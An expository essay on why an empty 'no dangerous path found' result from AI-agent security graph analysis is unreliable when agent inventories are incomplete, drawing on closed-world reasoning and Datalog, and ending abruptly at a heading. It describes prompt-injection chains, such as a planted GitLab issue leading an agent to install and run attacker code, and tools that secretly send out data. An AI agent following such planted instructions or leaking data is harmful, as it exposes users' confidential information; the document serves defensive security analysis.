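# Whether a "no dangerous path found" result means anything when the inventory of AI agents is incomplete

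## What does a "no dangerous path found" result say?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and in what order. Tools are operations such as reading a file, searching a wiki or sending an email. Companies give agents access to their accounts, documents and mail, and their security teams need to know whether those connections, taken together, could let confidential data get out. One way to check is to list every agent and everything it connects to, turn the list into a graph, and have a program search the graph for dangerous paths. If the program finds none, the result is "no dangerous path found". The value of that result depends on the list, and lists of agents are often incomplete.

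### Agents, tools and inventories

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its task, picks a tool, and uses the tool's output to decide what to do next, so nobody can work out in advance exactly which calls it will make. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore records every call that an agent's source code permits. In one of its examples, a research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email. The code shows that the handover can happen, which is enough for a security check, even though it doesn't show whether the handover ever will.

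Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and software. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The application running the agent requests the server's tool list, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the expected inputs. The model chooses from this list. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of MCP servers in public registries in the tens of thousands. MCP's rules for tools allow a server's list to change over time and to depend on the credentials sent with the request, so a scanner with narrow credentials can get a shorter list than the agent gets.

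An inventory is the recorded list of agents, tools, data stores, permissions and connections that an analysis uses. Microsoft, for instance, keeps one in its Defender security product, as a table with a row for each agent listing its tools, its knowledge sources and who may use it. In its documentation, Microsoft calls this table a "complete inventory" of the agents in Agent 365, its service for managing agents. That claim doesn't cover agents that were never in the service.

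The declared graph is the inventory drawn as a graph. Its nodes are agents and data stores, and its edges are recorded data flows. An edge runs from a store to any agent that reads it, and from an agent to any store it writes to. For agents on employees' own machines, Microsoft stores such a graph as one table of nodes and another of edges. A dangerous path is a chain of connections by which data or control reaches a place where policy forbids it. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a scanner that looks for such chains among tools. The scanner uses an agent's configuration and its MCP servers to build a graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools, and picks out those that would break security if the agent ran them.

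### Why the search is for chains

The danger comes from combinations of connections. Most single connections are harmless, or at least somebody approved them for a good reason. For example, a finance agent has to read the accounts, and a support agent needs to email customers to be of much use.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. The attacker's text matters because language models follow instructions wherever they find them. If an agent reads incoming mail, anyone who knows the address can send it instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Willison adds that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, so an agent can end up with all three without anyone deciding to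 combine them.

There is good evidence that components that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,598 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent, all of which had passed a marketplace's security review. It found 612 chains in which one skill's output feeds another and the result is a forbidden operation. In one chain, the first skill reads the issues on a GitLab software project and the second installs and runs projects. An attacker posts an issue that names a project to install. The agent reads the issue with the first skill and follows it with the second, which runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. Across nine pairings of agent framework and language model, an average of 79.2% of the chains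 worked. The 612 chains come from a whole marketplace, so a particular user is exposed only if the skills in a chain are installed in the same agent. Still, inspecting either skill alone would not have revealed the problem, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of multi-step attacks in which a compromise in one component spreads through later steps, and says that analysing components one by one is not enough. Vendors map these attack paths for their customers. An example from Microsoft (2026) runs from an internet-exposed interface, through an agent, to the sensitive data on which the agent bases its answers.

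### The finance and support example

Take a company with two agents and five places where data sits or goes. The Ledger holds the accounts. The Wiki holds internal pages, the Inbox receives customers' mail, and Tickets is the support queue. Outbound is mail leaving the company. The inventory has this in it:

| Agent | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Finance agent | Ledger | Wiki |
| Support agent | Inbox, Tickets | Tickets, Outbound |

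The policy's only rule is that Ledger data must not reach Outbound. Neither agent can break it alone, because the finance agent cannot access mail and the support agent cannot access the Ledger.

The table lists six edges. Two belong to the finance agent (Ledger → finance agent, finance agent → Wiki) and four to the support agent (Inbox → support agent, Tickets → support agent, support agent → Tickets, support agent → Outbound). A search by hand starts at the Ledger and marks every node its data could reach. The only edge from the Ledger leads to the finance agent, and the only edge from the finance agent leads to the Wiki. No edge leaves the Wiki, so the search stops with the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki marked. Outbound is not marked, so the result is "no dangerous path found".

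A "no dangerous path found" result is correct for the declared graph, and fairly cautious. The search treats anything the finance agent has read as possibly present in anything it writes, even though the agent might post only a holiday rota to the Wiki. The method therefore errs towards raising an alarm when edges are declared, but it can miss a dangerous path that uses an undeclared edge.

Now suppose that someone in the support department switches on a search connector, so that the support agent can look up product answers in the Wiki. It takes a few minutes and nobody tells the security team. This is a shadow integration: a working connection between an agent and another system that the security team has not recorded. The deployment now has a seventh edge, Wiki → support agent, and the search, if it had that edge, would carry on from where it stopped:

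Ledger → finance agent → Wiki → support agent → Outbound

Three of the four edges on this path were already in the inventory. The leak can happen without an attacker. For example, a customer writes to ask why a refund is late. The support agent searches the Wiki for "refund", finds a page where the finance agent has summarised the month's cash position, and quotes it in the reply. An attacker would make it worse, because the support agent could already receive mail from strangers and send mail, and the connector supplies the accounts.

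The search method can follow a path through the Wiki. When one agent writes to a shared store and another reads from it, Wang and colleagues draw a path from the first agent through the store to the second. But their rule requires both the write and the read, and the inventory lists only the write. Rerunning the search on the old inventory will therefore give the same empty result even after the connector goes live.

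### What can be missing, and what can be wrong

The inventory lists both the Wiki and the support agent but omits the search connector that links them. Gaps like this arise easily because tool lists change. A server that the security team recorded in March with two tools may offer five by June, even if the agent using it has not changed.

A missing item is an agent or a data store that is not in the inventory. If the marketing department has built a newsletter agent that reads the Wiki and sends mail, Ledger data can leave through that agent, and even a perfect record of the support agent's actions will not reveal it. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents can also create sub-agents while they work, in ways that operators do not always see. It recommends keeping a registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running. That comparison would catch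 the newsletter agent but not the search connector, because the support agent is both registered and running and so shows no mismatch.

A missing type of connection is harder to notice. The graph can't represent the link, however carefully people fill in the inventory. Suppose an analysis tool records which agents can call which tools and which agents can hand work to each other, but not how data flows. The security team could correctly enter the finance agent's tool for writing to the Wiki and the support agent's tool for searching it, and the graph would still show no path between the two agents. Some existing tools have this gap. Wang and colleagues compared their analyser with two older ones, Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, on a sample of 60 projects. Theirs recovered 1,222 data-flow edges, while the other two recovered none because they don't model data flow between agents and their tools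 or memory. Scanning more often won't fix this kind of gap, because someone has to change the model.

Wang and colleagues' analyser also has gaps. It covers only Python programs in five frameworks and works less well when developers invent their own structures. The researchers manually checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risks, and found nine risks the analyser had missed.

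In all of these cases, the inventory is incomplete but what it records is true. An inventory can also record something false. For example, it may list a rule that a person must approve every email the support agent sends, even though the support team turned the rule off last month. An analysis that relies on this rule will clear a path it should have flagged. Old entries can also cause the opposite error. Microsoft's agent table keeps several dated snapshots of each agent, and the documentation tells users to select the latest. A query that doesn't do this can return connections that somebody removed long ago, so the analysis reports paths that no longer exist.

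The same dangerous behavior in a tool can leave an inventory incomplete or make it wrong, depending on the tool's description. *ACaM* (2026), which presents a method for working out what an agent can do before it is deployed, discusses tools whose code does something dangerous that their description omits or contradicts. For example, a weather tool might also send data to an outside address. An inventory copied from its description would have a gap if the description left this out, or a false entry if it said the tool sends nothing. Under the MCP rules, applications are to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. Anyone compiling an inventory from those notes would be sensible to do the same.

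If the inventory has missing records but no false ones, a security team can conclude that any path the search finds also exists in the deployment, because filling a gap only adds edges, and adding an edge never removes a path. If some entries are false, a path the search finds may not exist.

### Two ways to read an absent record

The inventory has no entry for the support agent reading the Wiki. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not recorded is false, so the support agent does not read the Wiki and Ledger data cannot get out. The open-world assumption treats anything not recorded as unknown, so the same six edges are not enough to determine whether Ledger data can get out.

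A graph search can only follow edges that are in the graph. That is fine as long as people read the result as a fact about the graph, but in practice they read it as a fact about the company, and vendors encourage this. According to Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points*, a training text for administrators, a short or empty list of attack paths is "a positive security signal, not a platform issue". It is useful to tell administrators that the tool hasn't broken, but "a positive security signal" is a claim about the company's systems, based on a search of what Microsoft calls the customer's "cloud security graph". Microsoft combines that search with live checks of whether outsiders can reach an exposed system, but it presents these as a way to reduce false positives, and the finance and support example is a false negative.

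An administrator with an empty list therefore knows something definite about the declared graph but wants to know about the deployment. If the inventory is incomplete and nobody can say exactly where, can the administrator infer anything about the deployment from the empty list alone? If not, what would the security team have to establish about the unrecorded part before the administrator could?

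## How do analysis tools reach the result?

What an administrator can infer from an empty list of dangerous paths depends on how the tool produced it. A tool first collects facts about the deployment, such as which agent can read which store. It then applies rules to those facts until nothing new follows, and checks the results for anything forbidden. The rules come first here because they are easier to explain, but most of the problems arise in collecting the facts.

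### Rules that need several things at once

Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (March 2026) gives a precise version of the rule-applying step. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights or querying a database. Under a rule (S, T), a system that has every capability in the set S gains those in the set T. For example, a booking system that can look up the user's profile, search for flights and search for hotels gains the ability to find the best combined price. It needs all three capabilities. A set of capabilities V together with a list of such rules is a capability hypergraph. An ordinary graph is the special case where every rule has a single capability on each side.

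Suppose a system starts with a set of capabilities A. Its closure, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and to which no rule can add anything. A program computes it in rounds:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus everything in T, for each rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ

The program stops at the first round that adds nothing. Every earlier round adds at least one capability, so the number of those rounds is at most the number of capabilities in V. The final set is a fixed point, meaning that applying the rules again doesn't change it. A fast version counts each rule's missing preconditions and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the hypergraph.

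The policy specifies a set F of forbidden capabilities. The starting set A is safe if its closure contains none of them (cl(A) ∩ F = ∅).

An example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, shows why checking agents one at a time doesn't work. Suppose f is forbidden and the only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), which means that u₁ and u₂ together give f. For example, u₁ could be reading a confidential file, u₂ sending mail and f leaking the file. An agent with only u₁ is safe because the rule never fires, and so is an agent with only u₂. Together, the two agents have both capabilities, so the rule fires and the closure contains f. Two safe agents can't become unsafe together if every rule has a single precondition, because one of them alone could then reach anything the pair could reach.

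Joint preconditions seem to be common. *Safety is Non-Compositional* reports at least one in 42.6% of 900 recorded task runs from two public benchmarks (47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other). An automatic rule produced much of the labelling, human annotators checked a tenth of the runs, and replications on two more datasets were still pending. The figure is decent evidence that simple graphs misrepresent a lot of what agents do, but because the runs are ordinary tasks, not attacks, it doesn't estimate how many deployments are unsafe.

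### The same check in Datalog

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the hypergraph into Datalog, a small logic language from database research in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Each starting capability becomes a fact, and each hypergraph rule becomes an if-then rule. For each forbidden capability, an additional rule derives "forbidden" if that capability is reached. Spera proves that a starting set is unsafe in the hypergraph exactly when the program derives "forbidden".

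The finance and support example fits this form if each of the inventory's six edges counts as a fact, such as flow(Ledger, finance agent), flow(finance agent, Wiki) or flow(support agent, Outbound). A seventh fact, reached(Ledger), marks where the confidential data starts. Two rules do the rest:

- If reached(X) and flow(X, Y), then reached(Y).
- If reached(Outbound), then forbidden.

Spera's version of Datalog has no variables, so a strict translation would write out the first rule separately for each of the 42 ordered pairs of the seven nodes, but the result would be the same. The table shows what each round adds, first for the current inventory and then with the unrecorded search connector included.

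| Round | Six recorded flows | With flow(Wiki, support agent) added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ledger | Ledger |
| 1 | finance agent | finance agent |
| 2 | Wiki | Wiki |
| 3 | nothing new, stop | support agent |
| 4 | | Tickets, Outbound |
| 5 | | forbidden |
| 6 | | nothing new, stop |

In the middle column, the program stops without deriving "forbidden", and the tool reports that the deployment is safe. But no rule in the program derives "safe" directly from the inventory. Spera has to define it separately, with the rule "if not forbidden, then safe". Plain Datalog doesn't allow "not", so this rule runs in a second layer, after the first has finished. "Safe" therefore means that the program derived everything it could without deriving "forbidden". The inventory contains no statement such as "the support agent does not read the Wiki", and the program doesn't check for one. Spera also proves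 that adding facts can turn "safe" into "unsafe" but never the reverse.

When a tool derives "forbidden", it can list the rules it applied, in order, and anyone can replay them. For the right-hand column, that list has five steps. An empty result has no such list. To check it, a reviewer would have to confirm both that no rule can add anything more and that the initial facts and rules were complete, but the program can confirm only the first.

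The Datalog version also shows how joint preconditions can make two safe agents unsafe together in the finance and support graph, even though it has only ordinary edges. Each agent adds its own edges to the graph. The finance agent's two flows don't lead to "forbidden" on their own, and neither do the support agent's five, counting the connector. Together they do, because the first rule requires both data that has reached X and a flow from X to Y. One agent supplies the data in the Wiki, and the other supplies the flow out of it.

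This analysis takes little computing power. Spera shows that a tool can update its results after a change without starting over, so a company could run the check every time the inventory changes.

### Facts from source code

*Safety is Non-Compositional* takes the capabilities and rules as given and leaves learning the rules from logs for future work. In a real deployment, someone has to supply both, and the agents' source code is an obvious place to find them.

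AgentFlow, the analyser that Wang and colleagues built, recognises 143 constructs that five agent frameworks use to declare agents, tools, shared memory and handovers. It traces each name back to its definition, for example from an entry in an agent's tool list to the server that sends the email. Then it records facts in a fixed form, such as that one agent can call the email tool or that another writes to a shared session. It reports a risk only if text from a prompt can reach the agent, the agent can get to a sensitive tool, and what the agent has read can end up in that tool's inputs.

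AgentFlow finished analyzing 59 of 60 sample projects and ran out of time on the other, which was large. Wang and colleagues then ran it on 5,399 open-source projects, and it flagged 238 of them. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73. In another 25, the data path was real, but the tool at the end was less dangerous than AgentFlow had classified it, such as a database query that could only read. The paths AgentFlow reports are therefore nearly always real.

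AgentFlow is less reliable when it reports no risk. Among 100 agents with powerful tools that it had cleared, it missed nine risks, or roughly one for every eleven agents. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double. The main causes were homemade wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools that the program attaches while it runs, and custom orchestration. Wang and colleagues report how many edges AgentFlow recovered, but not what share of the real edges this was. Their manual check also relied on source code alone. If somebody connects an agent to a new system on a settings page, as in the support department, both AgentFlow and the people checking it would miss the connection.

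*ACaM*, from researchers at IBM and Pennsylvania State University, also starts from code. It divides an agent into components, such as its tools and its control loop, and the channels between them, such as files, network calls and shared variables. It labels each channel public, internal or secret, then follows secret data between components until the results stop changing, which is another fixed-point computation. In the paper's example, a news tool keeps its access token in a shared variable and a second tool sends the whole variable to a preferences service, so together they leak the token, though neither tool leaks anything alone.

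Code structure can show that a branch depends on a variable, but not whether the branch is a permission check. *ACaM* uses a language model to answer such questions, but the model's answers can't override what the code analysis has established.

The researchers tested the tool on 24 hand-annotated agents, of which ten were real and 14 were copies with hidden leaks inserted. It scored 0.983 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Its recall, which falls when it misses things, was 0.991, compared with 0.936 when the language model was removed. The researchers also scored the tool on seven facts about each inserted leak, such as which secret leaked and where it left the agent. It averaged 0.980, while the best language model working alone averaged 0.903. The most important fact for path-finding is the full sequence of calls from the secret to the exit, which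 *ACaM* failed to recover completely in 7% of cases and the language models in 40%.

These very good numbers come from leaks that the researchers chose and put in the sort of code that the tool reads. They also ran the tool on 43 unmodified agents, where they confirmed by hand all 123 paths it had rated critical and built working attacks for ten of its findings. Nobody knows how many paths the tool missed in those agents, because nobody has a list of the true ones.

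For this question, the most useful idea in *ACaM* is that the analysis records a third value, UNKNOWN, instead of "no" when it can't resolve a piece of code. A plain graph would leave the connection out. If a program builds a file path while running, the tool can't tell which file it will open, so it labels the file internal by default. Treating all such files as secret would cause too many false alarms, and *ACaM* accepts that the default will miss some real leaks. Compiled components and remote services whose code isn't available are outside the tool's scope. An agent missing from the inventory gets no value, not even UNKNOWN.

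### Facts from running the tools

Security teams often don't have the code of a tool they want to use, and its description may be false. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence: the tool's description, the system calls it makes while running, its effects in a test environment with simulated services, and its source code where available. The system turns this evidence into facts and applies rules written in Answer Set Programming, which is related to Datalog but handles exceptions better. A simple rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network.

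The test used eight ordinary tools and eight malicious variants of real tools. The variants still did the original tools' normal jobs and kept their descriptions. The table shows how many tools in each group the rules rejected as the evidence grew.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Ordinary tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 |
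| Plus effects in test runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many ordinary tools as malicious ones, so they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. The third row has the best overall result. At that stage, two malicious tools got past the rules with a restriction or a warning, but all eight ordinary tools received restrictions too, so a restriction does not mark a tool as malicious. Test runs also reveal only the branches that the test executes, so a tool that misbehaves on one particular input can look safe. Reading the source code caught one more malicious tool but also made the rules reject two useful ones.

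Ravindran and Deochake also tested their system on 20 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for a task, 12 with a single action and eight with a combination. With the full set of rules, every version of the system got all 20 right. They then removed the rules about combinations from one version, written as ordinary hand-coded checks, but kept all the facts. That version still got the 12 single actions right but wrongly allowed four of the eight combinations. The removed rules are meant to stop combinations such as a database tool reading records and a GitHub tool then updating an outside project, where each tool is acceptable alone. A "no dangerous path" result can therefore be wrong even when the record of every tool is complete, if the analysis lacks a rule about combining them.

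The perfect score means less than it seems to, because the researchers say they designed the scenarios and the rules together. They also warn that an incomplete fact can produce a wrong decision even though the rules are deterministic. This seems true of all these systems, since deterministic rules can produce the same wrong result every time.

 

### Facts from permissions

Commercial attack-path products can start from configuration instead of code: who may log in as whom, which role may change which service, and which account trusts which other. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes how the security company SpecterOps extended its product BloodHound Enterprise to Amazon's cloud and to Microsoft's identities for AI agents. Kohler is the company's chief product officer, so this is a vendor's account.

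Such a graph is good at finding access that no single policy grants. In one of Kohler's scenarios, an automated build account in a development environment has no direct access to production, but it can modify a small cloud program that runs under a more powerful role. That role can take on a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production. Someone reading the policies one by one would probably miss this path. Agents create similar chains. An employee with few privileges may be able to use an agent that acts with the credentials of the person who built it, and so reach data that the employee cannot open directly.

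At launch, the Amazon extension covers ten services, with more than 20 types of resource and over 150 kinds of relationship. SpecterOps chose the services where its consultants most often see attackers gain privileges or move between systems. That is a sensible way to choose, but the graph won't include relationships that run only through other services. Kohler likewise promises paths across platforms only where the relationships are "present and modeled". The announcement doesn't give figures for how many real paths the product finds or misses.

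In the finance and support example, permissions might reveal access that source code would not. The search connector needs permission to read the Wiki, so a product that collects permissions from the Wiki could detect this access even though nobody declared the connector. It is less clear whether the product would then report a path, because the relationships Kohler describes are mainly about gaining access to identities and resources. In the example, the data moves because one agent writes a page and another quotes it.

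### A check that refuses to run on an incomplete map

A tool could also give no result while its record has a gap. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) describes a checker that does this for one kind of gap. The checker began with a trading application that has an AI component, and with a safety document listing actions the component must never take, such as placing an order.

The application already had a test for this. It searched the source file where the AI component starts for a list of forbidden strings, mostly function names, and passed if it found none. The list was out of date. It included "place_order", which appeared nowhere in the program, but omitted the functions that placed and sold orders, which appeared four and eleven times.

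Takashita replaced the list with a map. The map specifies the dangerous capabilities, the entry points where untrusted input arrives, and the capabilities each entry point may have. The checker reads the source code, works out which functions call which, and follows the calls from every entry point. The check fails if they reach a capability that the map doesn't allow for that entry point. When the checker can't determine what kind of object a method is called on, it treats the call as dangerous if the method has a dangerous name.

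The completeness rule requires the map to list every destination that the code passes to the program's write function. The program uses this same function to write to the AI component's run log, which the component may write to, and to the trading ledger, which it may not. If the checker finds a destination that is missing from the map, it doesn't run, so a developer who adds a destination without listing it gets an error instead of a clean result. Drawing up the map also exposed a false statement in the safety document, which said that the AI never bought anything without approval. The monitoring component did buy without approval, though only on a practice account.

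To test the checker, Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application:

| Planted hole | Old string list | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call to the order function | missed | caught |
| Call under another name | missed | caught |
| Call through a helper function | missed | caught |
| Order call on an object of unknown type | caught | caught |
| Direct write to the ledger file | missed | caught |
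| Extra function exposed to the desktop interface | caught | caught |
| Opening an outside web address | missed | caught |
| Starting a command from a settings module | missed | caught |

Following calls scored eight out of eight, while searching for names scored two. The test was small, and the tool's author ran it on their own program with holes they had chosen. It is good evidence that following calls works better than searching for names, but weak evidence about how many holes the checker would miss in other programs.

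Takashita then ran the same checker, unchanged, on a second program, a note-taking application that exposes 38 functions to its interface. The first run reported that three of them could reach a dangerous capability, when in fact 11 could. The checker had two flaws that the trading application had not revealed. It followed messages that the interface sent with the "invoke" command but not those sent with "send", and it failed to recognise a module when the code added a prefix to its name. Takashita fixed both flaws in an afternoon. All 11 functions were dangerous by design, such as one that opens a browser, and the repaired checker found both vulnerabilities planted in the second program.

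The completeness rule doesn't catch this kind of error. It compares the map only with the calls that the checker has found, so it misses any call that the checker can't detect. The count of 11 has the same weakness, because it would also leave out a third blind spot. Eight of the 35 functions that the first run cleared could reach a dangerous capability, and the run reported them the same way as the other 27.

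## Why does a missing record not prove a missing path?

Most of the tools described so far finish by reporting that nothing forbidden can happen, because they have derived nothing forbidden. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, logicians and database researchers worked out when this inference is valid, using flight timetables and suppliers' stock lists as examples.

### Concluding "no" from a failed search

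Reiter (1977) introduced the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* with an example. A database lists four teachers (a, b, c and d) and records that a and b teach student B. Asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d. That answer does not follow in ordinary logic, because no record states that c or d doesn't teach B, and an unrecorded fact may still be true.

One remedy is to record the negative facts too. Even this tiny database would need eight of them, twice the number of positive ones, and in a large database the negative facts would swamp the rest. Reiter's alternative is to store only positive facts and apply a rule to everything else:

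If the database D does not prove a basic fact F, treat "not F" as true.

With this rule the answer is c and d. But Reiter says the rule "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knew whether teacher a taught student C, it would be wrong to apply it. Reiter thought that most applications met this condition, and gave an airline's flight database as an example. That seems right for airlines, since an airline decides which flights it operates and can record each one. An agent inventory is different because the support department can connect its agent to the Wiki without updating the inventory.

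Reiter also proved that the closed-world assumption never causes a contradiction in a consistent database of plain facts and simple if-then rules. Agent inventories usually have this form, so a gap in the inventory will never show up as a logical error. Recording an either-or fact, such as "the support agent reads either the Wiki or the Handbook", can cause a contradiction. The database proves neither half, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. An administrator who records a vague suspicion may therefore get an error that they would have avoided by recording nothing.

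Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, approached the problem from the side of computation. Clark's rule lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that any conclusion the program reaches this way also follows from a "completed" database, which treats the recorded ways for something to be true as the only ways. For the company with the finance and support agents, the completed database contains a statement like this:

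Data flows from X to Y *if and only if* the pair (X, Y) is one of the six recorded flows.

Nobody at the company ever wrote the "only if". The inventory supports only the "if" half, and the rest comes from the inference rule.

Clark's rule and Reiter's can give different results on the same graph. The support agent both reads Tickets and writes to it, so a simple program working backwards from Outbound would check whether Ledger data has reached the support agent, then Tickets, then the support agent again, and so on. The proof neither succeeds nor fails, so the program can't apply Clark's rule. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) describes the smallest case of this, a program whose only rule is "p if p". The round-by-round search avoids the problem by stopping when a round adds nothing. It then treats everything it hasn't reached as unreachable, which is Reiter's assumption.

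Apt and Bol distinguish two uses of this kind of reasoning. In the first, the information is complete, as in a railway timetable, which leaves out connections that don't exist only to save paper. In the second, the information is incomplete, and people draw a conclusion they may have to withdraw. They hear that Tweety is a bird and conclude that Tweety can fly, until they learn that Tweety is a penguin. When the inventory is incomplete, an empty list of dangerous paths is closer to the second use, though administrators tend to read it like a timetable. They have to withdraw the conclusion that no dangerous path exists when they learn about the search connector.

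### Possible worlds

In *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, Imieliński and Lipski (1984) treated an incomplete table as a description of many complete tables, any of which might be the true one. They required a system that answers questions from such a table to derive no incorrect conclusions and to derive every valid conclusion that its query language can express.

A possible world is one complete state of affairs that is consistent with the record. Write D for the recorded facts and W(D) for the set of possible worlds. If no record contains a blank, the definitions in Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Incomplete Data*, reduce to these:

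Closed world: W(D) = {D}

Open world: W(D) = {D′ : D ⊆ D′}

Under the closed-world assumption, the only possible world is the one that contains exactly the recorded facts, whereas under the open-world assumption, any world that contains those facts is possible, whatever else it contains.

Now let Q be a question and Q(D′) its set of answers in the world D′. A certain answer is true in every possible world, and a possible answer is true in at least one:

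certain(Q, D) = ⋂ {Q(D′) : D′ ∈ W(D)}

possible(Q, D) = ⋃ {Q(D′) : D′ ∈ W(D)}

In the open-world version of the question about student B, c and d are possible answers but not certain ones. For a yes-or-no question, "no" is certain exactly when "yes" is not possible. So we can be certain that there is no dangerous path only if there is none in any world consistent with the record. Finding no path in the record itself is not enough.

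### Why "path" is certain and "no path" is not

A query is monotone if adding facts never removes an answer. In symbols, D ⊆ D′ implies Q(D) ⊆ Q(D′). *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange* (Hernich, 2011) lists Datalog queries as monotone. The path search is a Datalog query, so it is monotone too. The proof of monotonicity also covers rules with joint preconditions.

Let Cᵢ be everything the search has reached after i rounds on the inventory D, and let Cᵢ′ be the same for a larger set of facts D′. We claim that Cᵢ ⊆ Cᵢ′ for every i.

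1. At the start, C₀ ⊆ C₀′, because D′ contains every starting fact in D.
2. Suppose Cᵢ ⊆ Cᵢ′, and suppose that a rule (S, T) fires on D in the next round. Then S ⊆ Cᵢ, so S ⊆ Cᵢ′ as well. D′ contains the same rule, so the rule fires there too and adds T. Hence Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ₊₁′.

The search therefore reaches in D′ everything it reaches in D. If every record in the inventory is true, the real deployment is one of the open worlds, so any path the search finds also exists in the real deployment.

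For "no path", let A be the set of permitted additions, meaning the unrecorded facts that nothing known to the team rules out. Every possible world consists of D plus some part of A. The largest is D ∪ A, and by the proof above it contains every path that any of the others contains. So:

"No path" is certain if and only if the search finds no path in D ∪ A.

One permitted addition that completes a path is enough to make "no path" uncertain. If the team can't rule out any additions, the permitted ones include a direct edge from the confidential data to the exit, so "no path" isn't certain for any inventory.

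A reported dangerous path can also be wrong when the inventory is incomplete, if the definition of "dangerous" depends on something being absent. Suppose a tool reports paths on which no person approves the outgoing mail. If the inventory omits an approval step, the tool may report a path that does have one. The chain of connections still exists, but it isn't dangerous by the tool's definition. A team that wants findings it can be certain of should have the tool report the chain and its recorded approvals separately.

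### The finance and support example again

Once the search connector is in the inventory, the path it completes is certain, and nothing else the security team discovers will remove it.

With only the six original edges, "no path" is not certain. Between two agents and five places there are 20 possible reading and writing connections, so 14 are unrecorded. Five of the 14 would complete a dangerous path on their own:

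| Unrecorded connection | Path it would complete |
|---|---|
| Support agent reads Ledger | Ledger → support agent → Outbound |
| Support agent reads Wiki | Ledger → finance agent → Wiki → support agent → Outbound |
| Finance agent writes to Inbox | Ledger → finance agent → Inbox → support agent → Outbound |
| Finance agent writes to Tickets | Ledger → finance agent → Tickets → support agent → Outbound |
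| Finance agent writes to Outbound | Ledger → finance agent → Outbound |

The other nine are harmless for this policy, even all together, because none of them carries data out of the group containing the Ledger, the finance agent and the Wiki. If any combination of the 14 might exist, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible worlds. Only the 2⁹ = 512 worlds with none of the five have no dangerous path. The inventory is the same in all 16,384 worlds, so searching it gives the same result in each.

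The worlds aren't equally likely, so 512 out of 16,384 doesn't mean a 3% chance of safety. Somebody probably would connect a support agent to a wiki, but probably wouldn't have a finance agent write to the customer inbox. The count is evidence only that the six edges don't settle whether a dangerous path exists.

### Blanks and missing rows

Nutt and Razniewski's *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* distinguishes two ways a database can be incomplete: a record can be missing, or it can be present with a value left blank. The difference matters here because a blank value leaves far fewer possibilities for what the complete database could contain than a missing record does.

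Suppose the security team sees in a log that the support agent reads one further store, but the log doesn't give the store's name. The team adds a row, "support agent reads ⊥", where ⊥ stands for the unknown name. Suppose also that the inventory is otherwise complete, so only the blank may vary. The possible worlds are then the ways of filling it in:

| Store that the blank stands for | Dangerous path? |
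|---|---|
| Ledger | yes |
| Wiki | yes |
| Inbox or Tickets | no, since the support agent already reads both |
| A store to which neither agent writes, such as a product handbook | no |

A path is possible but not certain. The search on the original six edges found that Ledger data can reach two stores, the Ledger itself and the Wiki. The team can be certain there is no path once it rules out both as the store the agent reads, even if it doesn't know which store the agent does read. For example, the team can rule out both if the connector's settings show that the connector can open only product documentation, and neither the Wiki nor the Ledger is product documentation.

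This conclusion fails if rows may also be missing. Even if the team correctly fills in the blank with the handbook, the support agent might also read the Wiki through a second connector that appears in no log the team has seen.

A program could also handle the blank naively, treating it as the name of a new store different from all the others. This gives exactly the certain answers to the question "is there a path?" Console and colleagues illustrate it with a graph that has an edge from 1 to an unknown node and an edge from that node to 2, so there is certainly a path from 1 to 2, whatever the unknown node is. The naive method is unreliable for concluding that there is no path. In the deployment example, it would create a store that nobody writes to, find no path through it, and clear the deployment, even though the unknown store may be the Wiki.

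It also matters whether two blanks stand for the same thing. Imieliński and Lipski compare tables that use one symbol for every unknown with tables that label each unknown. In their example of a labelled table, a databases course has an unknown teacher x on Monday and the same x on Thursday. A table with one symbol for every unknown can't show that the teacher is the same. If the finance agent writes to an unnamed shared folder x, and the support agent reads x and sends mail, a leak is certain. If the inventory lists both folders as "unknown", the leak is only possible. A team that knows the two folders are the same should record that, even if it can't find out the folder's name.

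### Database software makes the same mistake

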